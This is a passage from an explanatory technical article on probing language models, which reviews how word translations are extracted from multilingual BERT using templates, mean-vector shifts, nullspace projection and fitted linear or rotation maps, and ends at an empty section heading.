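# Linear and non-linear probes: what extracting word translations from a language model shows about what it encodes

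## What probes are and what "encodes" can mean

A probe is a procedure, usually a small classifier, that reads a property out of the internal vectors of a neural network. A researcher runs text through a language model, collects its internal vectors, and trains the classifier to predict something from them, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier does well on new text, the researcher usually concludes that the model "encodes" parts of speech.

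The strength of that conclusion depends on the probe. A classifier flexible enough to fit almost any pattern may have learned the task itself, while a rigid one may fail even though the information is there in a more complex form. This problem arises for Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, they asked a multilingual model to translate words by filling in a sentence, and its top answer was right 44.9% of the time. A linear operation on the model's vectors was right 10.5% of the time. They took the results to suggest that the model stores most of its translation information in a non-linear way. Whether that follows depends on how the vectors are produced and on what "encodes" means.

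### From text to hidden states

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model looks up a vector for each token in a table learned in training, adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

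Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For every token it computes weights over the positions that the token may look at, and takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from them:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V come from multiplying the hidden states by learned matrices, dₖ is the length of each row of K, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both sports and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

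The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. In the original design it is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

which means: multiply by a matrix, set negative numbers to zero, multiply by another matrix. Each part adds its output to its input before a rescaling step, so the identity of the original word can leave a trace a long way up the stack.

At the top, the model has to turn a vector back into words. It holds one vector per vocabulary item, the output embeddings, and scores each word w by the dot product of that word's vector with the final hidden state h, give or take a constant for each word:

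score(w) = e_w · h

A softmax turns these scores into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The scores are a linear function of the final hidden state, so a linear probe can read off whichever word the model is about to predict.

### Multilingual BERT

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a transformer, to recover a random 15% of the tokens in a text from the context on both sides. The model predicts each original token from the final hidden state at its position. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They used this mixture to reduce the mismatch between training and later adaptation to other tasks, where the mask symbol does not appear. They also trained the model to decide whether one sentence really followed another, but that task matters less here.

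Multilingual BERT was trained in the same way on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) reports that it has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers, 179 million parameters and a shared vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens. Hugging Face's model card, *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, which was written later, gives the vocabulary as 110,000. Training undersampled the large Wikipedias and oversampled the small ones, relative to their size.

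Wu and Dredze note that Multilingual BERT was trained without pairs of words, sentences or documents linked across languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, add that the input has no language marker and that nothing in the design pushes translations towards similar vectors. Some links exist anyway, because a string such as "DNA" has the same vocabulary entry in every language. But when Pires and colleagues trained the model to tag parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, it tagged Hindi, in Devanagari script, with 91% accuracy, even though the tagged training data contained no Devanagari words. The same experiment gave only 49% from English to Japanese. They guess that tokens common to all the languages, such as numbers and web addresses, pull the words around them into a shared space.

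Word translation is a good test for probing because nobody trained the model to translate. Any correct translations extracted from its vectors come either from what it learned from the separate Wikipedias or from the extraction procedure itself.

### Two kinds of probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method formally. A model f turns an input x into a hidden state f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g predicts some property z from that hidden state. The researcher trains g on labeled examples without changing f. Belinkov points out that the probe's score, such as 87.8% accuracy, depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model and the data it was trained on.

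The simplest common choice is a linear probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the hidden state and p is a list of probabilities, one per label. Each row of the matrix A belongs to one label and picks out a direction in the vector space, and the further h lies along it, the higher the score for that label. (Strictly, the constant b makes the function affine; the probing literature calls it linear anyway.) A property is linearly decodable if such a function recovers it from a stated set of vectors, at a stated accuracy on unseen items.

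The usual non-linear alternative puts one hidden layer in between:

p = softmax(W₂ max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

The linear probe has about 35,000 adjustable numbers for BERT-sized vectors and the 45 part-of-speech tags that Hewitt and Liang use. The non-linear probe has about 814,000 with 1,000 hidden units, the default in their experiments. It also has greater capacity, meaning that it can fit a wider range of input-output functions, including arbitrary ones.

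### The exclusive-or example

A linear probe cannot compute the exclusive-or of two coordinates. Suppose the vectors are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the label is 1 if exactly one coordinate is 1, and 0 otherwise. With two labels, a linear probe reduces to one score, s = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b, and predicts 1 when s is positive. Labeling all four points correctly requires positive scores at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their sum, a₁ + a₂ + 2b, must be positive. It also requires scores of zero or less at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so their sum must be zero or less. But that sum is also a₁ + a₂ + 2b, so no choice of a₁, a₂ and b works. At best, a linear probe can label three of the four points correctly.

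A hidden layer with two units solves the problem.

| Point | Label | u = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | v = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | u − 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Was the exclusive-or in the vectors, or did the probe compute it? One can say that the probe did the work. The vectors hold two separate bits and nothing about them reflects this particular way of combining the two. The same small probe, with other weights, would have fitted any labels at all: there are 16 ways to label the four points, and it can match every one. (The linear probe matches 14, missing only exclusive-or and its reverse.)

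On the other hand, the vector completely determines the label. Suppose the network had supplied a third coordinate, the product x₁x₂. The label would then equal x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is a linear function of the three coordinates, so the linear probe's accuracy would rise from 75% to 100%. The third coordinate adds no information, since it can be computed from the other two, but it arranges the information so that a linear probe can use it. A transformer can make this kind of change itself, because its feed-forward part has the same form as a probe with one hidden layer (BERT replaces the hard cut at zero with a smoother curve). A linear probe may therefore succeed at one layer after failing at the layer before.

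### How strong should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang point out that if the vectors keep all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe will learn any task from them, given enough labelled examples. A very large probe trained on enough word pairs could act as an English-French dictionary, translating from hidden states that only identify the English word. It could translate equally well from the word's number in the vocabulary list, and nobody would say that the number encodes French. Testing on unseen items helps detect memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a probe that has learned the general rule from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to measure how well the same probe learns random labels.

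A weak probe avoids this trouble but runs into the exclusive-or problem. Hewitt and Liang report that people who prefer simple probes want to find easily accessible information. For the opposite view, they cite *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ten tests for simple linguistic features of sentence vectors. On this view, the vectors might encode a useful property non-linearly, and a linear probe would then understate it.

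Much of the disagreement comes from the verb. "The model encodes X" can make at least three claims:

- **X is computable from the vectors.** Some function, however complicated, recovers it.
- **X is easy to read off.** A function from a stated simple family, such as the linear ones, recovers it after a stated amount of training.
- **The model uses X.** Its own later computation depends on X, so that changing X inside the vectors would change what comes out.

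Whether a property can be computed from a hidden state, whether a linear probe can read it, and whether the model uses it are separate questions, even with two coordinates. The exclusive-or can still be computed in a network whose output depends only on x₁, but the network doesn't use it. A network whose next layer computes u − 2v does use it, at a point where every linear probe fails. A property can also be easy to read even if the model doesn't use it. The only reliable inference is that a property the model uses must be computable from its hidden states, though possibly not from any single one, because attention lets the model combine information from several tokens.

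### How probing papers moved between the claims

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to evaluate them in more detail than performance in an application would allow. Neuroscientists were already applying linear classifiers to brain scans, a method called multi-voxel pattern analysis, which Keller and Eisenmann describe as essentially equivalent to linear probing. Each measurement in a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a researcher can record every number in a language model.

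Early work on probes used similar terms for different questions. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied how easily a classifier can read information from each layer. They found that linear separability rises steadily with depth and explained this as a side effect of training, which imposes separability on the last layer. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, studied how a network performs its task. They trained networks on nested arithmetic expressions, hypothesized procedures the networks might follow, derived what the hidden states should then contain at each step, and trained classifiers to check. Belinkov reports that they preferred linear classifiers because a complex one may infer features that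 the network does not use. They were thus treating ease of reading as a sign of use, but a network does not necessarily use the features that a linear classifier can read.

Researchers interpreted probe failures just as loosely. Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues as writing that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". That inference would be wrong for any linear probe on the exclusive-or vectors. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, proposed probing as a general method for any sentence representation. In the version Belinkov cites, they write that a property for which no classifier can be found is not encoded in the vector, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". The qualification changes the meaning of "encoded" from whether the property can be computed from the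 vector to how easily it can be read from it. Belinkov was a co-author of the paper, as was Yoav Goldberg, who later worked on the 2020 translation study.

His survey concludes, more modestly, that probes with good controls can support relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted, but that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support. Claims that the model uses the property require experiments that intervene in the model.

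Researchers still sometimes infer what a model is doing from a probe's accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann describe a linear classifier that, after some preprocessing, tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The classifier does worse in later layers, and they note that the information may be gone or may only have stopped being linearly separable. But they also conclude that the model is "determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers, even where it goes on to give a wrong answer. The accuracy figure shows that a linear function can separate the two kinds of statement in the test set, but no probe's accuracy can show whether anything later in the model uses that difference.

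## Two ways to get word translations out of multilingual BERT

Gonen and colleagues compared two methods, neither of which is a trained classifier. The template method gives the model a fill-in sentence with a masked slot for the answer. The shift method is a linear operation that subtracts one average vector from the source word's vector and adds another. (They call it "analogies-based", after the word-vector arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".) Both methods produce a single vector, which the output embeddings turn into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, so the same measures apply to both.

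### The test words

The test words come from NorthEuraLex, a database with translations of 1,016 words into 107 languages. Gonen and colleagues translated from English into 11 of these languages. Because a single masked slot holds only one token, they dropped every pair in which either word takes more than one. This left 2,851 pairs: 452 for Spanish, 429 for French, 352 for Italian, 347 for Dutch, 243 for Romanian, 224 for Russian, 214 for Japanese, 199 for Turkish, 191 for Arabic, 158 for Hebrew and 42 for Korean.

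The filter makes the test easier than a random sample of a dictionary would be, since most words that tokenizers store whole are frequent ones. It also weights the test towards a few languages. The four Romance languages supply 52% of the pairs and Korean 1.5%, so we can learn almost nothing about Korean from the overall scores.

Gonen and colleagues also removed the source word from every ranking before counting. The English word itself often comes first. If the model ranks "nose" first and "nez" second, for example, "nez" counts as the top answer. This is common practice with vector arithmetic, and they note that it mainly affects accuracy at rank 1. But words spelled the same in both languages, such as "animal" in English and Spanish, share one vocabulary entry, so removing the source word also removes the correct answer. They don't mention whether they left such pairs out.

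### Asking with a template

On their poster, Gonen and colleagues use the translation of "nose" into French as an example. The procedure is:

1. Write the sentence "The word 'nose' in French is: ___.", with the mask symbol in place of the blank.
2. Run multilingual BERT on it once and take the final hidden state h at the masked position.
3. Score every vocabulary item w by the dot product e_w · h, plus the constant for that word.
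4. Remove "nose", sort the rest by score, and note the position of "nez".

Gonen and colleagues tried seven wordings and list them from best to worst:

| Wording, filled in for "nose" and French | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The word 'nose' in French is: ___. | Best, used for all reported results |
| 'nose' in French is: ___. | Reasonable |
| Translate the word 'nose' into French: ___. | Reasonable |
| What is the meaning of the French word ___? 'nose'. | Reasonable |
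| What is the translation of the word 'nose' into French? ___. | Failed completely |
| The translation of the word 'nose' into French is ___. | Failed completely |
| How do you say 'nose' in French? ___. | Failed completely |

They give no figures for the lower six. A person would treat the first and sixth sentences as the same request, but one gives the best results in the study and the other gives nothing. They also don't mention using a separate set of words to choose the template. If they chose it on the test words, the reported score is the best of seven attempts and so is biased upward, though probably only slightly with 2,851 pairs.

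The final hidden states at the masked position cluster by target language when plotted with t-SNE, an algorithm that draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. So by the last layer, the vector at that position strongly reflects the language requested in the sentence.

### Masking the language instead

The clusters led Gonen and colleagues to try a reverse test, in which they gave the model both words and masked the name of the language, as in "The word 'nose' in ___ is: nez." They ran this test on the 47 non-English languages in NorthEuraLex whose English names are single tokens.

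The model's top prediction was right 98.6% of the time for Greek, 94.3% for Russian, 63.7% for French and 50.3% for Spanish, but only 6.9% for Romanian and 0.3% for Slovak. It mostly confused languages within a family, such as Dutch with German, but it also often predicted "English", probably because the sentence around the slot is in English. Accuracy tended to be higher for languages with more Wikipedia articles (a rank correlation of 0.53).

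Gonen and colleagues point out that the best results are for widely spoken languages and those with their own script. Armenian and Georgian also have their own scripts, but they reached only 6.0% and 0.0%. Ukrainian was the first answer only 14.7% of the time but among the top five 83.1% of the time, as one would expect if the model recognises Cyrillic letters and ranks Russian first.

This test provides weaker evidence about translation than the first one. The model can identify Greek from its alphabet alone, without using the word's meaning. One could check whether meaning matters by pairing "nose" with the French word for "dog". If the model still predicted "French" as often, its predictions would not depend on what the words mean. Gonen and colleagues don't report such a check.

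### Shifting by the average vector

Multilingual BERT uses the same table of vectors to look up its input tokens and to score its output. The shift method uses only this table, without running the model's 12 layers.

Gonen and colleagues took sentences from transcripts of TED talks, picked one random token from each, and looked up its vector. According to their code page, they used 5,000 tokens per language, excluding fragments that continue a word, for the 15 most common languages in the collection. These include English and all 11 target languages. They averaged each language's 5,000 vectors to get its mean vector, assuming that the differences between words cancel out while whatever marks the language remains. They did no tuning at this step.

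To translate "nose" into French, they computed

q = e(nose) − mean(English) + mean(French)

and scored every vocabulary item w by e_w · q. Multiplying this out shows what the shift can do:

score(w) = e_w · e(nose) + e_w · (mean(French) − mean(English))

The first term measures how similar w is to "nose". The second is a bonus for w that depends only on the two languages, not on the source word. The method therefore ranks words by their similarity to "nose" and then moves the ones that look French up the list. This is unlikely to bring "nez" to the top unless it is already more similar to "nose" than most other French words are.

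Unlike the template, the shift method can translate from languages other than English. Gonen and colleagues ran it on every pair of their languages and found high accuracy between related ones, such as Arabic and Hebrew, or French, Spanish and Italian.

### The scores

As a baseline, Gonen and colleagues took the words in the table whose vectors were closest to the source word's vector, without any shift.

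| | acc@1 | acc@10 | acc@100 | Mean rank | Mean log rank | Better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.036 | 0.244 | 0.575 | 4,303.4 | 4.58 | – |
| Shift method | 0.105 | 0.463 | 0.737 | 2,458.1 | 3.19 | 89.8% |
| Template method | 0.449 | 0.703 | 0.845 | 243.4 | 1.68 | 91.6% |

Accuracy at k (acc@k) is the share of test words whose correct translation is among the k highest-ranked candidates. The last column gives the share of pairs for which the method ranked the correct word strictly higher than the baseline did.

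A few very bad failures can dominate the mean rank in a vocabulary of over 100,000 items, and the log rank limits their influence. The figures in the log-rank column fit the definition in the text, which is the average of the logs. The caption calls them the log of the average rank, which can't be right because the natural log of 243.4 is about 5.5. Converting the figures back with natural logs gives a typical rank of about 5 for the template, 24 for the shift and 98 for the baseline.

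The baseline does surprisingly well. Without any adjustment for language, it places the translation among the 100 closest words in the table for more than half of the pairs. The shift roughly triples the baseline's accuracy at rank 1, and the template's accuracy there is more than four times the shift's. The gap between the two methods is much smaller further down the ranking, and their win rates against the baseline are almost equal.

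Gonen and colleagues conclude from these results that "most of the parallel information is not linearly decodable from mBERT", where "parallel information" means the correspondences between words in different languages. They regard the template's score as a lower bound on how much of this information the model holds, and the shift method as a strictly linear way to recover part of it. They are less sure why the template works. They suggest that the training data may contain some translated text, but leave the question to later work.

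Their conclusion rests on the lower scores and on a second t-SNE plot, in which the vectors from the shift method did not cluster by target language at all. They describe these vectors as much less structured, but the formula for q largely explains this. For any word, such as "nose", the vectors into French and into Italian differ by the same amount, mean(French) − mean(Italian). If the language means are close together compared with the distances between words, the plot will group the translations of "nose" together, whatever their language. The plot is evidence about the size of the shift, and it would look the same if the shift found every translation.

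### The part-of-speech figures

Gonen and colleagues also break down the results by part of speech, in a table that they almost certainly mislabel as the template's results. Their figures are below, with an average weighted by the number of pairs and the overall scores for comparison.

| | acc@1 | acc@10 | acc@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns (1,765 pairs) | 0.113 | 0.494 | 0.741 |
| Adjectives (363 pairs) | 0.105 | 0.418 | 0.706 |
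| Verbs (323 pairs) | 0.039 | 0.317 | 0.645 |
| Weighted average | 0.102 | 0.459 | 0.723 |
| Shift method, all pairs | 0.105 | 0.463 | 0.737 |
| Template method, all pairs | 0.449 | 0.703 | 0.845 |

The three groups cover 2,451 of the 2,851 pairs and contain about 250 correct answers at rank 1. An overall accuracy of 0.449 would require about 1,280 correct answers, but even if the model got all the other 400 pairs right, its overall accuracy would be only 0.23. To reach its overall score, the shift method would need about 49 correct answers from those 400 pairs, which is plausible. The baseline figures in the same table average to 0.038 at rank 1, close to the overall 0.036, so the pairs and the averaging method do match.

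As far as public records show, the label has never been corrected. Gonen and colleagues posted only one version of the preprint, on 16 October 2020, and the publisher's record for their workshop paper lists no erratum or revision.

The study breaks down results by part of speech only for the shift method, where nouns come first, then adjectives, then verbs. It has no such breakdown for the template. Gonen and colleagues noted that all three groups scored below the overall average, and guessed that pronouns and other closed classes of words must be easier to translate. Most of that difference disappears when the groups are compared with the shift method's own overall results. The remaining difference is consistent with their guess, since the other 400 pairs score about 0.12 at rank 1 and 0.82 at rank 100, slightly better than the three large groups.

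### Finding the directions that mark a language

The shift method assumes that a word's vector is the sum of one part that encodes its language and another that encodes its meaning. Gonen and colleagues tested this assumption separately by finding the directions that let a linear classifier identify the language, then removing them.

They used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had introduced a few months earlier, mainly to remove gender from word vectors. For languages, it works like this:

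1. Train a linear classifier to predict the language from the vectors. It has a matrix W with one row per language, and all it takes from a vector x is the product Wx.
2. Find the nullspace of W, which is the set of all vectors x with Wx = 0. Vectors in this set give the classifier nothing to go on.
3. Replace every vector with the closest point in the nullspace. If W is a single row w of length one, this means x′ = x − (w · x)w. For example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), w · x is 2, so x′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), and w · x′ is 0.
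4. Train a new classifier on the new vectors. It can often still beat guessing, because several directions carry traces of the language. Project again, and repeat.

The process can stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label, or after a fixed number of rounds. The result is a matrix P that removes all the directions found. Its complement, I − P, keeps only those directions. When the labels are languages, these directions span the language-identity subspace.

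The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on an older set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. As they had expected, a network with one hidden layer could still tell them apart, with 85.0% accuracy. So a non-linear probe may still be able to identify the language of a vector that the method has made "language-neutral".

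### What happens when those directions are removed

Gonen and colleagues ran 20 rounds on the output embeddings and another 20 on final hidden states from running text, using the same 15 languages. They don't give the size of the resulting subspaces. With one row per language, 20 rounds could remove as many as 300 of the 768 dimensions.

They first checked how well the vectors group by language. They sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were languages, using only distances, and compared the clusters with the true languages. The score, called V-measure, is 100% if every cluster holds only one language and every language falls into only one cluster.

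| | Original vectors | Language-identity subspace only | Subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output embeddings | 35.5% | 61.8% | 11.5% |
| Final hidden states | 80.5% | 90.35% | 11.4% |

Both rows move in the direction the assumption predicts. The final hidden states separate much better than the output embeddings, including for the Romance languages and for the Taiwanese and mainland varieties of Chinese. Gonen and colleagues suggest that the upper layers pick up subtler cues, such as syntax or topic. Another, simpler reason is that the output embedding table has one vector per string, so "de" has the same vector in French, Spanish and Dutch talks, and no method can separate those occurrences by language. A hidden state depends on the surrounding sentence, so it can differ between them.

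For the second check, the researchers took 6,000 tokens from English sentences and had the model predict a word from each final hidden state, with and without the language-identity directions. They used a separate classifier to determine whether each predicted word was English. They also measured how similar the top ten predictions were to the original word, using word vectors that other researchers had aligned across languages.

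| Language directions removed from | English in top 1 | English in top 10 | English in top 50 | Similarity to original word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.1% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 0.471 |
| Output embeddings | 90.6% | 52.0% | 43.7% | 0.443 |
| Hidden states | 90.8% | 48.4% | 40.3% | 0.460 |
| Both | 86.8% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 0.438 |

Before the removal, the top ten predictions for "mother" included the Spanish, German and Dutch words for it, along with "father", "native" and "mary". Removing the language directions replaced those last three with the Russian, Greek and Polish words for "mother". The model already gives translations a high score at an ordinary English word, and the removal moves more of them into the top ten. "Mother" stayed first, as the original word did in all four examples, which helps explain why the first column hardly changes.

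Gonen and colleagues argue that the removal leaves meaning intact because similarity drops only slightly, from 0.471 to 0.438. This would be more convincing if they also reported how similar unrelated words are on this scale, or what happens after removing an equally large set of random directions. The "mother" list is good evidence that the predictions are not noise, but it is one of four examples they picked.

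The 20 rounds may also have removed more than they needed to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares the 35 rounds of the gender experiment with a single projection based on averages. The single projection prevented linear classifiers from predicting gender about as effectively and disturbed the rest of the space less. Most of the other effects of the 35 rounds appeared after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender. Gonen and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could still identify the language after each round, so we can't tell when their procedure reached the equivalent point.

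### Removing only the average

The idea of treating a language as a constant offset is older than the shift method. Pires and colleagues had matched sentences with their translations more accurately by correcting for the average difference between two languages. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser then tested the idea more systematically in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019). They averaged the hidden states of each sentence into a vector, then subtracted the mean sentence vector for that language. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020), they explained that this should work because very frequent items such as function words dominate a language's mean, while the words that vary from sentence to sentence, and carry most of the meaning, average out.

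Libovický and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the language before and after the subtraction. In the 2019 paper, its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 28.5%. In the 2020 paper, which covers 73 languages, it fell only from 96.0% to 85.3%. They still describe this as removing language information "to a great extent", but 85% accuracy among 73 languages shows that much of that information remains.

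Both figures are higher than a fully trained linear classifier should reach on exactly centred vectors. Suppose a linear classifier ignores the vectors and predicts each language at its overall frequency. The slope of its training loss with respect to one language's weights is proportional to the gap between the overall mean and that language's mean. Exact centring makes every mean zero, so all the slopes are zero, and because the loss is convex, the classifier can't improve. With 73 equally common languages, it would be right about 1.4% of the time. The experiments must have departed from these conditions, perhaps through incomplete training, means computed from slightly different vectors, or a classifier that wasn't strictly linear. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures, so they are a poor guide to how much of the language signal lies in the mean.

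The test on meaning is easier to interpret. Libovický and colleagues looked for the translations of 3,000 sentences in six languages by finding the closest vector in the other language. They found the right translation 77.6% of the time with the original vectors and 83.8% of the time after subtracting the means. Accuracy was 98.3% when they instead fitted a linear map into the English space on a small set of translated sentences.

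## Fitting a map from one language to another

The shift method uses no translation pairs. A researcher with a dictionary can instead use some known pairs to fit a function, called a learned map, that sends the English vectors to the French ones. The researcher then tests the map on other words. Its accuracy depends partly on how wide a range of functions the researcher allows.

### From a shift to a network

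Suppose the dictionary supplies n pairs, with English vectors x₁ to xₙ and French vectors y₁ to yₙ, each a row of 768 numbers. The usual objective is to choose the map f that minimises the sum of squared distances:

Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

The objective stays the same for every kind of map. Only the permitted functions change.

| Map | f(x) | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | x | 0 |
| Shift | x + b | 768 |
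| Rotation | xW, with WᵀW = I | 294,528 |
| Affine map | xW + b | 590,592 |
| Network, 768 hidden units | max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ | 1,181,184 |

A rotation matrix (counting reflections as rotations) has 589,824 entries, but its columns must have length one and be at right angles to each other. Those 295,296 conditions leave 294,528 free parameters. A rotation turns all the vectors together without changing their lengths or the angles between them, whereas an affine map can also stretch and skew them.

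A rotation can't shift the vectors, so researchers often subtract each language's mean before fitting one. An affine map can reproduce any shift or rotation. The network can reproduce any affine map on a given set of vectors, because a large enough b₁ keeps every hidden unit above zero, where the cut has no effect.

For a shift, the best b is mean(y) − mean(x). Shuffling the French column of the dictionary changes neither mean, so b stays the same, which means a shift can't learn which word goes with which. An affine map can generally fit up to 769 pairs exactly, even if they are shuffled, so only its score on words not used in the fit shows whether it has learned to translate.

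The best affine map also has a formula. If X and Y are the matrices of centred English and French vectors, the map's matrix is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. Researchers usually add a small penalty on large entries of W to keep the inverse stable. The network has no such formula, so they train it step by step.

### The best rotation

Finding the best rotation is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Peter Schönemann solved in 1966. The task is to minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I. Multiplying out gives

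‖XW − Y‖² = ‖XW‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotations preserve length, so ‖XW‖² is the same for every W, and only the last term matters. The best W is the one that makes tr(WᵀXᵀY) as large as possible.

The matrix XᵀY is the cross-covariance of the two sets of vectors, up to a constant factor. Its singular value decomposition is

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with no negative entries. Substituting this turns the trace into tr(ZΣ), where Z = VᵀWᵀU is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds one, so the trace can't exceed the sum of the diagonal of Σ. It reaches that sum when Z = I, which gives

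W = UVᵀ

For example, suppose two English words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), and their French translations have (0, 1) and (−2, 0). No single shift takes both words to their translations, because the first would have to move by (−1, 1) and the second by (−2, −2). The formula, applied here without centring, gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a quarter turn that sends both words exactly to their translations. It would send a third English word at (1, 1) to (−1, 1), so we can test the map by checking whether that word's French translation is near (−1, 1).

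### From a point to a word

A map produces a point in the target language's space. To get a word from that point, researchers usually compare it with the vector of every candidate word and choose the word with the highest cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The whole procedure is called bilingual lexicon induction, and papers on it usually report precision at 1, also called acc@1.

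In some regions, the target words are so dense that nearest-neighbour search has difficulty picking out the right one, a problem that *How Lexical is Bilingual Lexicon Induction?* (Kohli, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes as "hubness". This can lower the score even if the map is good. A common correction adjusts each distance by the word's average distance to its nearest neighbours. The test dictionary can also lower the score. Kohli and colleagues use one that lists a single translation per test word, so a correct synonym counts as an error.

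*Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013) started this line of work by fitting an unconstrained linear map between word vectors trained separately for each language. Xing and colleagues added the orthogonality constraint in 2015. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the later research as finding that the constraint usually improves both stability and accuracy. The constraint can improve accuracy even though every orthogonal map is also a linear map, because the unconstrained map is only guaranteed to have the lower squared error on the pairs it was fitted to, and the test uses other words and counts correct matches.

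Kohli and colleagues report that non-linear methods such as LNMap (Mohiuddin et al., 2020) did better than linear ones on many language pairs. They also cite a 2018 study by Søgaard and colleagues that challenged the assumption behind rotations, that the word vectors of two languages form nearly the same shape. Where the shapes differ, no rotation can match them exactly, and a non-linear map could fit better.

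### Maps fitted on multilingual BERT

Gonen and colleagues did not fit a map of this kind. The closest substitute comes from Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*. They built one vector for each of the 100,000 most frequent words in a language. They ran each word through a model, either alone or in sampled sentences, and averaged the hidden states over the word's tokens and over several layers. They used uncased multilingual BERT and separate BERT models trained mainly on one language each.

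They then fitted linear maps on 5,000 word pairs and tested them on another 2,000, for ten pairs of languages. They used VecMap, a program that adds steps such as centring and rescaling to the basic map. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, in which a correct translation counts 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. For each kind of BERT, the table gives the scores from the setting with the best overall average. It also gives scores for fastText, an older method that assigns each word a single fixed vector.

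| Word vectors | English–German | English–Russian | English–Finnish | English–Turkish | All ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.610 | 0.522 | 0.488 | 0.433 | 0.448 |
| One BERT per language | 0.540 | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.456 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.277 |

Mean reciprocal rank is never lower than acc@1, so on average these maps put the right word first for at most 27.7% of the test words. That figure isn't directly comparable to the shift method's 10.5%, because the languages are different, six of the ten pairs don't involve English, the candidates are all words of the target language, and many words consist of several tokens.

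Comparisons within the study are safer. When Vulić and colleagues averaged only multilingual BERT's input vectors and its two lowest layers, with words in context, the score was 0.178. Averaging over all the layers raised the score by more than half, to 0.277, with the same kind of map. The shift method used only the input vectors.

A single model trained on 104 languages did much worse than separate models. Vulić and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a multilingual model has to divide its parameters among all its languages. If the score mainly reflected links between languages inside a model, the multilingual model should have done better, so the score seems to depend more on how good each language's vectors are.

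Vulić and colleagues also wondered whether linear maps suit BERT's vectors. Vectors from the separate BERT models beat fastText's on most of the single-language tests but averaged lower on both cross-language tests. They didn't fit a non-linear map, so their results can't show how much of the translation information in multilingual BERT a linear map misses.

More accurate systems fine-tune multilingual BERT first. Kohli and colleagues report that adding fine-tuned multilingual BERT to a fastText system trained on 5,000 pairs raised precision at 1 from 54.9% to 57.75% for English–German, and from 41.35% to 44.74% for English–Turkish. But fine-tuning changes the vectors, which makes it harder to tell what the original model had learned.

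### Models trained on one language each

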